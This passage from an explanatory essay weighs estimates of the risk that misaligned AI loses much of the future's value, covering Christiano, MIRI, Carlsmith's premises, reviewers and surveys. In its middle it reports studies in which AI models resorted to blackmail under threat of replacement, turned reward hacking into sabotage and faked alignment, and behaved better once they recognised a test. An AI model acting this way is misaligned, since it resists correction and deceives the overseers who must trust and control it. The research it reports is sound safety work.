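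Christiano and MIRI disagree about how much ordinary effort could achieve, and they use breeding as an analogy. MIRI often points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction and got creatures with other goals. Christiano imagines people trying to breed an animal slightly smarter than themselves that is also docile and friendly, and he thinks it might well work. MIRI answers that the animal's friendliness wouldn't survive a radical increase in its intelligence. Christiano replies that it wouldn't have to, because the new animal could help breed a slightly smarter friendly one, and so on. MIRI suspects that something would gradually go wrong along the way. Neither side had made much progress persuading the other.

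### When the chances aren't independent

Christiano himself said that simple multiplication is wrong here. An incompetent civilisation is more likely to fail both at solving the problem and at agreeing not to build dangerous systems.

For example, suppose civilisation is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The three middle rows of the table are 20, 40 and 30 per cent if it is competent, and 80, 93 and 90 per cent if it is incompetent. The averages are practically the same as before, but the chance that all three go wrong is about 2 per cent in the competent case and 67 per cent in the incompetent one. This raises the overall chance from 20 to 35 per cent, and the expected loss from 12 to 21 per cent. If the first four things went wrong together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the expected loss would be 45 per cent.

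The table treats each defence as a complete success or a complete failure, but Christiano expects partial successes to add up, which would lower the number. A partial theory that makes the engineering easier, reasonably good work by the engineers and some caution from companies might be enough together, even if none would be enough alone. If combinations like this saved 40 per cent of the futures that the table counts as lost, the 21 per cent would fall to between 12 and 13 per cent.

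Failure in one row can also make success in another more likely. If researchers try the obvious methods and learn why they don't work, they will have a stronger case for telling everyone to stop. Christiano expects that if the problem is insoluble, better evidence of that will probably emerge than anyone had in 2019. MIRI thought people already had enough evidence to know that the problem was hard, so it took the general lack of concern as a bad sign about how people would behave later. Christiano wasn't yet convinced himself, and he wasn't surprised that others weren't either. He said he might be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI if he believed both that the problem was insoluble and that nobody would ever be able to explain this better than MIRI already could.

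Two more of the optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed, Shah and the AI researcher Adam Gleave, also mentioned figures of about 10 per cent, but these do not corroborate Christiano's because the three figures measure different things. Christiano's is a share of value. Shah's is the chance of human extinction left over from his 90 per cent estimate. Gleave's is his probability that the problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position suggests.

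In the comments on Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah said that at another time of day he might have answered 80 or 95 per cent instead of 90, though probably not 70 or 99. He said his number was far from MacAskill's even though they agreed on most things except how to combine the considerations. He expected to agree more with MacAskill than with a random safety researcher who also said 90.

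Shah's 10 per cent also depends heavily on his expectation that AI progress will be gradual. He told AI Impacts that he would put the chance of disaster at 70 per cent if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though he was much less certain of this than of his other estimates. If his overall risk is 10 per cent, he can't give such a jump more than about a one in seven chance. Someone who shared his other views but thought a jump was as likely as not would have to put the risk at 35 per cent or more.

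### From 10 per cent to 1 in 20,000

Christiano wanted the number in order to decide whether the problem is worth working on. He told AI Impacts that this depends on the fraction of the expected future at stake multiplied by how much that fraction responds to effort. If people understood the problem really well in advance, he thought, they might cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5. One additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction:

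$$\frac{0.10-0.05}{1000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

He called this "a good deal". It means one career saves a twenty-thousandth of the expected value of the long-run future, which is an enormous amount if that future is as large as Bostrom's estimates suggest. The interviewers had agreed to set aside the ethical question of whether to value the future that way.

Any error in the first factor, the risk, changes the answer in proportion. If good work would still halve the risk, the answer is 1 in 200,000 for a risk of 1 per cent and 1 in 5,000 for a risk of 40 per cent. But someone who would devote a career to a 1 in 200,000 share of the future doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10.

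The halving is probably the weakest part. It assumes that much of the risk comes from ignorance that research can remove, and that developers would act on the results. If the main danger is that companies neglect safety to compete with each other, they might not use a good theory even if they had one. And if alignment is either easy or close to impossible, as Christiano's view of algorithms suggests, research would be less likely to change the outcome. A proof of impossibility could still help, though, by persuading people to stop.

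The thousandth comes from his view that about a thousand people working full time for 20 years could halve the risk, because almost nobody cared about the problem. That works out at 1 in 400,000 for each year of one person's work. The calculation assumes that everyone contributes equally, but the first people in a field usually find the easiest gains. If the field started with 50 people and each doubling of its size did as much good as the last, somebody joining at the start would contribute about 1 in 3,000 and the thousandth person about 1 in 60,000. The 2019 figure is therefore a poor guide to the value of joining the field now that it is much more crowded.

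Hanson, the fourth person in the series, doubted that early effort would achieve much. According to Shah, he thinks work is far more effective once the problem is clear or somebody has a concrete design to examine. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to pay attention to the issue and the other resources to be saved for later. He also worried that the field's thousands of "fans" would predict disaster so confidently that the public would stop listening when it failed to arrive. On that view, an additional person could do harm, which a calculation with only positive factors can't represent.

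### What would change his mind

Christiano expected more powerful AI systems to supply much of the missing evidence. His most vivid example to AI Impacts was a system that is nice in order to gain people's trust and betray them later, "despite modest effort to prevent it". He also wanted to see how systems behave in situations unlike their training, and whether they learn and exploit things that simple oversight misses. Evidence of lower risk could come from progress in alignment research, or from institutions that handle similar problems well.

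He was hopeful about adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on those. But he knew that a system might misbehave only when it sees a sign that is easy to recognise and hard to fake, such as proof that nobody is testing it. Developers could then never show it a convincing example. He thought they might solve this problem by examining what happens inside the system, while MIRI thought such methods missed the real problem.

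By 2025, researchers could test for some of this behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) placed 16 AI models from several developers in invented companies and gave them harmless business goals. The models then faced a threat of replacement or a company plan that conflicted with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, and direct instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. Such an instruction is certainly a modest effort, but the scenarios left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and impulsive blackmail is quite different from the patient deception that Christiano had in mind.

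*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and also started to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked on tasks as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating or presenting it as acceptable during training, which kept the bad behaviour from spreading to other tasks.

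Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive correction in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests that differed from its training, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is checking, which was also Christiano's worry about adversarial training.

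These results affect the first two rows of the table most directly. If they raise the chance of a real problem to 100 per cent, the expected loss rises from 12 to 18 per cent. If they also reduce the chance that ordinary effort fails from a half to a third, the loss returns to 12 per cent. The case for the first change is strong, at least if a "real problem" means one that developers have to work to fix. The second is harder to justify while researchers can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the model detecting that it is being tested.

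## What do step-by-step calculations of the risk give?

Christiano listed several ways humanity might escape disaster but put numbers on only a few of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument for worrying about misaligned AI into six premises and gave each a probability of coming true by 2070. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it.

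The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how having power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

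| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
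| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 3 is the hardest to interpret. A system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one, and Carlsmith thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. The gap between premises 4 and 5 is also large. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people would still have time to recall products, pass laws or ban some kinds of system.

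Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Moderate increases in two premises bring the result almost that high. Raising premise 4 to 80 per cent and premise 5 to 60 per cent gives 9.5 per cent. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

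### What the last premise measures

The 95 per cent in the last row is Carlsmith's probability that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, not a share of value. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He hadn't thought about this premise very much.

If "drastically" means by more than half, premise 6 would have a probability of zero even if every AI takeover were certain to destroy 40 per cent of the future's value. The probability would rise to 100 per cent if the certain loss were 60 per cent.

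To turn Carlsmith's result into an expected loss, we have to assume how much of the value of an aligned future would survive a catastrophe. If 5 per cent survives, his 5.1 per cent probability of catastrophe becomes an expected loss of 4.9 per cent. If half survives, the expected loss is 2.6 per cent. On the same two assumptions, his later estimate gives expected losses of more than 9.5 per cent and more than 5 per cent. Takeovers that fall short of a catastrophe have a probability of less than 0.3 per cent, so even if each of them destroyed 40 per cent of the future's value, they would add only about a tenth of a percentage point.

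The 2021 result is well below Christiano's 10 to 20 per cent, partly because Christiano didn't set a deadline. If we treat premise 1 as certain and keep the other probabilities the same, Carlsmith's product rises to 7.9 per cent, and the expected loss rises to 7.5 per cent with a retained share of 5 per cent. The same adjustment applies for anyone who now thinks that such systems are practically sure to be possible by 2070. Carlsmith's later estimate is probably within Christiano's range.

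### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Of the 12 whose reviews are public, six put the overall risk by 2070 at 2 per cent or less, and six put it at 3.5 per cent or more. The table shows ten of the 12, with the premises in Carlsmith's order.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
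| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
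| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The other two are Soares, at more than 77 per cent, and an anonymous computer scientist, at less than 0.001.

Because the probabilities multiply, we can work out how much each premise contributes to a disagreement. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent and Garfinkel's to 0.4 per cent, a ratio of more than 100. Their estimates differ by a factor of 5 on the difficulty of alignment, about 3.2 on the step to disempowerment and about 2.6 on the date. The other three premises account for the remaining factor of about 2.6. Estimates for alignment, disempowerment and the date also vary a great deal across the rest of the table, while most reviewers agree with Carlsmith that a permanent loss of power would probably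 be a catastrophe.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gives the most detailed argument against premise 5. He expects the first dangerous system to appear alongside other capable AI systems and rival armies, which could fight it. Governments could also stop shipments of computer chips or destroy data centres. Carlsmith replies that rivalry among the powerful doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Humans compete fiercely with one another, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees still have very little say in what happens to them.

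Of the reviewers, Aschenbrenner also argues most directly about what a future under AI would be worth. He thinks people would try very hard to stop an AI with terrible goals and would probably succeed, so any AI that does take over is likely to be only slightly misaligned. For example, it might maximize economic output, properly understood, but neglect opera. He compares the most likely result to a victory for a political party one dislikes. He also thinks AI systems might have better values than people, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality.

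If he is right about the first point, premises 5 and 6 aren't separate questions, because the easier it is to stop a dangerous AI, the rarer takeovers become and the milder the remaining ones are. Carlsmith thinks that in most cases people would have wanted to prevent the takeover and failed. He also doubts that a future devoted to something like economic output would stay good once an AI pursued it to extremes. His objection seems stronger for an AI that hides its goals, because people can't resist the worst systems hardest without knowing which they are.

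In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 per cent) and much lower ones for the last three (25, 5 and 40 per cent), and estimated the overall risk at 1 per cent. Carlsmith moved his own estimate only somewhat towards theirs, because their arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

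### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but calls that number much too low. He reduces the argument to three steps with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He also complains about what people sometimes call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and gets an overall probability that is too low.

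Splitting the risk into more steps can lower the estimate because people don't like to sound too certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can't get a total above 53 per cent from six steps, or 28 per cent from twelve. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that anybody can add steps, such as the universe not being destroyed by a freak physical event first. Ten extra steps at 99 per cent each would lower the total by about a tenth without adding any information about AI.

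It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the time AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, tests and early warnings have already failed to prevent it, so the probability of premise 5 should reflect that situation. A forecaster who still pictures today's world will probably be too optimistic.

A disaster could happen even if some of the six premises were false. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even if the commercial incentives were weak. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound. In an online exchange with Bensinger, he doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10 per cent. That would be a correction of five points, compared with one or two in his report.

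Bensinger objected partly to the answer itself. An estimate of 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that this disaster won't happen by 2070. If it is going to happen, he argued, a long and careful study shouldn't leave someone nearly certain that it won't. He allowed that such near-certainty can be reasonable when an outcome requires many unlikely things to happen together. The objection doesn't show that Carlsmith made a mistake, because someone who correctly gives 5 per cent to each of 20 disasters should expect about one of them to happen. But Bensinger also usefully asked what the world would have to look like for the calculation to give a high number.

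Soares thinks Carlsmith has the structure the wrong way round, because survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs five successes, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is about 33 per cent. Lifland made a similar criticism. He wanted forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, because humanity could avoid disaster until 2070 and still be in danger.

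Carlsmith replied that a forecaster who doesn't break the argument up can easily overlook how many things it requires. He rewrote it with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also restated it in terms of things going well. These checks are weak evidence that the method is sound, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

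The reviewers provide a better test. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers came to only 0.4 per cent, and said he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain might have biased the answer downwards, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 per cent, although his premises multiply to 44. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall estimate. (The figures are group medians, which don't have to multiply to the median total.)

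The product was lower than the direct judgement each time, so how the question is laid out seems to affect the answer. We can't tell from this which answer is better. Another commenter noted that good forecasters break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. So the lower number might be more accurate.

### Are the premises too easy to accept?

Some reviewers thought that Carlsmith had assumed too much before he started multiplying probabilities. His argument relies on the idea that AI systems with many different goals would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad's separate paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to support this idea, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues. If the idea is wrong, premise 3 has much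 less support. Thorstad gave that premise a probability of one in a thousand.

Garfinkel was also sceptical that AI systems would tend to seek power, and about comparisons between training an AI and human evolution. He thought that selecting for systems that don't seek power might be fairly easy in practice. Wallace suspected that people won't know how to build APS systems until they understand AI goals much better, in which case they might develop the dangerous systems and the means of controlling them at the same time. That would be good news, but only if developers need to understand a system before they can train it.

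Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. The whole story feels to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he thinks such stories are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, gave the premises his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 per cent, then decided he had underestimated premise 4 and raised his overall estimate to about 4 per cent.

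Such doubts can justify an estimate below 5 per cent, but they don't easily justify Thorstad's total of about 1 in 5 million. Even a 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities are the right ones to use makes the overall risk at least 0.05 per cent, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. To stay near 1 in 5 million, Thorstad must be practically certain that the argument for higher numbers is wrong.

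### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They suppose that AI will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and then consider four things that might:

- a technical plateau, in which the science turns out to be too hard and nobody can build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity
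- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which powerful AI systems exist but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Each probability below assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The five forecasters are imaginary.

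| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this figure to the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. They also describe a forecaster who gives each safeguard a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working. The chance of destruction is then between 32 and 81 per cent, although they put the lower end at 24 per cent.

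The paper rejects the strong optimist's view because it finds serious problems with every safeguard. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country would gain by breaking it. AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources, or because people are trying to control them. Oversight would have to keep working as AI became more powerful, and developers would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more capability. The paper concludes that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Even if the two plateaus have a combined chance of 80 per cent, keeping the risk below 5 per cent would require a chance of more than 75 per cent that alignment or oversight succeeds if neither plateau happens.

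Rory Svarc replied that the paper doesn't establish that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues answered that people might not be able to deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and that they were considering failures over thousands of years. That is much longer than the period Carlsmith considered. If oversight has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of failing is about 4 per cent by 2070 but about 86 per cent over 2,000 years.

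Their definition of destruction also differs. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems rule but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Humanity could still lose most of its potential in such a future, so the chance of destruction can be much lower than the expected loss.

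### Similar beliefs, different totals

The survival stories are alternative ways to avoid disaster, like those on Christiano's list, and the chance of disaster is still calculated by multiplying the chances that each one fails. This isn't the structure Soares wanted. If a forecaster's answers are consistent and cover the same events over the same period, both layouts must give the same total. In practice, the totals can differ because people answer each question separately.

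Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's first five probabilities and then considers the four rescues. Premise 1 roughly matches the technical plateau, premise 2 the cultural plateau, and premise 3 alignment. Premises 4 and 5 together correspond to a failure of oversight. Premise 6 is unnecessary if we count any permanent loss of power as destruction.

| What has to go wrong | Carlsmith's layout | Survival layout |
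|---|---|---|
| No technical plateau | 65% | 65% |
| No cultural plateau | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment fails | 40% | 40% |
| Oversight fails | 65% × 40% = 26% | 50% |
| Total | 5.4% | 10.4% |

Only the oversight row differs. In Carlsmith's layout, the forecaster gives two moderate answers, 65 and 40 per cent, without noticing that together they imply a 26 per cent chance that oversight fails and a 74 per cent chance that it works. When the same person considers oversight as a single question, 74 per cent may seem overconfident, so they put the chance of failure at 50 per cent, and the total nearly doubles. Comparing the layouts shows the forecaster which belief to examine, but it doesn't show which figure is right.

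The effect is stronger for someone who is cautious about every specific prediction, because they give low probabilities to both the harmful steps and the rescues. If they give 40 per cent to each of six harmful steps, all of which must happen, the risk is 0.4 per cent. If they instead give 40 per cent to each of four rescues, all of which must fail, the risk is 13 per cent.

The longer period raises the total further. A forecaster who gives APS systems a 65 per cent chance of being possible by 2070 might give them 95 per cent over the next few thousand years. That change alone raises the 10.4 per cent in the table to 15.2 per cent.

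## What do surveys and forecasting panels find?

People who run surveys about AI usually ask how likely a disaster is, and rarely how much of the future's value it would destroy. Bensinger came closest to the second question in May 2021, when he sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four answered.

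Bensinger asked how likely it is that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity doesn't do enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20 per cent and the mean was 30. He then asked how likely the same loss is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended, which is close to an alignment failure in Christiano's sense. This time the median was 30 per cent and the mean was 40. One person answered about 2 per cent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96.

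The standard for "enough" in the first question is very high. Bensinger told respondents to imagine ten thousand top researchers working on safety as emulated minds, for 200 years of their own time, before anybody builds advanced AI. Some respondents thought alignment might fail even then, or that the people building the AI would ignore the results, so they gave a higher answer to the second question.

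The expected loss implied by the second answer depends on what people meant by "drastically", which Bensinger had left vague. If a typical failure destroys 95 per cent of the future's value, the median of 30 per cent implies an expected loss of 28.5 per cent, well above Christiano's range. If it destroys half, the expected loss is 15 per cent, in the middle of his range. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10 per cent as drastic, while Ord would require the loss of most of the value.

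Respondents' comments show that their answers could depend heavily on how they read the question. One person who answered 50 per cent was including futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to bring about a nearly ideal world, and said a narrower reading would give about 15. Another answered 56 per cent, but 38 if the question was taken literally, because the people deploying an AI might want something terrible. A reader later suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to lose, and Bensinger agreed that a number in the question would have been nice.

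Answers also varied by employer. On the second question, the five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80 per cent. The average was about 21 per cent for those at OpenAI and 28 per cent for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. The 17 who named no employer averaged 45 per cent. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would fall from 40 to about 35 per cent.

Bensinger warned that people with particular views might have been more likely to reply. He works at MIRI, and respondents who knew that he expected things to go badly might have leaned towards his view. But the results fell short of his 2017 prediction that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10 per cent chance to a claim like the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 he could check (58 per cent) did so.

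### A lower number from a similar group

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent theirs, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, many of them at the same organisations. The 75 who replied gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, and a mean of 23 per cent, for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These figures include catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, so they should be higher than the answers to Bensinger's second question.

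Several things could explain the difference. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But that can't explain all of it, because the median in Bensinger's survey was 26 per cent even among people who named another employer. People in the earlier survey also chose a probability from a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which Bensinger thought would make low answers seem more normal. One of the organisers suggested that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two are supposed to mean almost the same thing. Both samples were also small enough for chance to matter.

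Respondents also estimated the risk if people associated with longtermism, effective altruism or the rationality community did no further work on AI safety or governance. The median rose from 10 to 25 per cent. AI Impacts asked Shah about roughly the same condition, and his answer implied a 10 per cent risk, although his figure covered only extinction caused by AI systems working against people.

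The main part of the survey asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it probably happened. They had five scenarios to choose from:

- a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world
- many AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans permanently lose theirs
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic
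- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't show agreement that the five are about equally likely. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

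So two people in this field who both put the risk at 10 per cent may be worried about quite different disasters. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them half of the probability between them. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.50), a sixth of the median answer to Bensinger's second question. (Medians don't have to combine this way across a whole group.)

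### What published AI researchers say

Most AI researchers don't work on these risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. Only about 10 per cent said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans.

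Nearly all respondents answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Number of answers | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome | 661 | 51% | 10% |
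| Future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The second question is the closest to alignment failure. Its answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI advances could lead to such an outcome. Yet the median was twice as high. This exaggerates the difference, because people tend to give round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of them say 10 per cent or more, the median can be 5, and it becomes 10 when the share passes one half. Here a difference of four percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

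The same thing may have happened between the 2023 survey and the next one, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the first question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. But the mean for that question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent across all three versions rose from about 47 to 51 per cent. Researchers had probably become a little more worried, but not twice as worried.

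The estimate also depends on whether we use the median or the mean. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a minority with very high answers can raise the mean a lot. If you think each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is appropriate, and for 2024 it gives an expected loss of about 17 per cent, assuming 5 per cent of the value is retained. If you think the highest answers are careless, the median may be better, which gives 9.5 per cent. Both figures are close to Christiano's, although the survey question also covers outcomes he leaves out, such as deliberate misuse of AI.

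(The paper on language models put the first question to 241 of them, from 33 developers, and found that they also put the risk at about 10 per cent. This isn't much of a second opinion, since language models learn from text written by people, which includes plenty of discussion of these surveys.)

### Why the large surveys don't measure a share of value

Extinction and permanent disempowerment count equally in these questions, though people disagree about how much of the future's value would survive disempowerment. A respondent could give disempowerment a 10 per cent probability while thinking it would destroy very little of that value, but no one asked respondents how much they thought would be lost.

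Grace and colleagues asked almost all respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the latter. In 2023, the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave at least 5 per cent to "extremely bad".

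These answers still don't give us the share of value that could be lost, because the categories have no numerical values. Suppose a respondent gives 30 per cent to "extremely good", 65 per cent to "on balance good" and 5 per cent to "extremely bad", and an extremely bad future is worth nothing. If a merely good future is worth nearly as much as an extremely good one, the expected shortfall is about 5 per cent. If it is worth a tenth as much, the shortfall is about 64 per cent. Most of that 64 per cent comes from merely good futures being worth less than extremely good ones, and the answers don't show how much of this, if any, is due to misaligned AI.

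We can't infer respondents' expected losses from their policy preferences either. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey said they would feel most optimistic with faster AI progress, 34 per cent with slower progress and 29 per cent with the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which over half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone who sees a 10 per cent risk might favour faster or slower progress, depending on whether they think a slower pace would make AI safer.

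### Do good forecasters expect less?

AI researchers know the technology, but they aren't trained forecasters. In 2022, Karger and colleagues brought both kinds of expert together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Grace and colleagues report that the 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, about eight times as high, and the 15 specialists in general existential risk gave 4.75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI experts' median is wide, from 0.49 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for the superforecasters.

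The superforecasters' figure is far below Christiano's 10 to 20 per cent, but it covers only extinction by 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives AI-caused extinction a 3 per cent chance, but thinks that only one AI takeover in four (an invented figure) would kill everybody. That implies a 12 per cent chance of a takeover. If takeovers leave 5 per cent of the future's value, the expected loss is 11.4 per cent, nearly four times the chance of extinction. The superforecasters who considered Carlsmith's premises in 2023 gave a higher figure, 1 per cent, for humanity permanently losing power by 2070. They were a different panel, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the broader question.

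Even with the broader definition, superforecasters were much less worried than most people who work on AI safety. Their record is a reason to take them seriously, but it mostly comes from questions that were settled within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting AI takeovers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, is trying to build a more relevant record by asking AI experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and checking them as the dates arrive. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That threshold is easier to check than "disempowerment", but it is a less direct measure of the long-run loss. Humanity might recover fully from such a disaster, and the question leaves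 out a takeover that kills no one.

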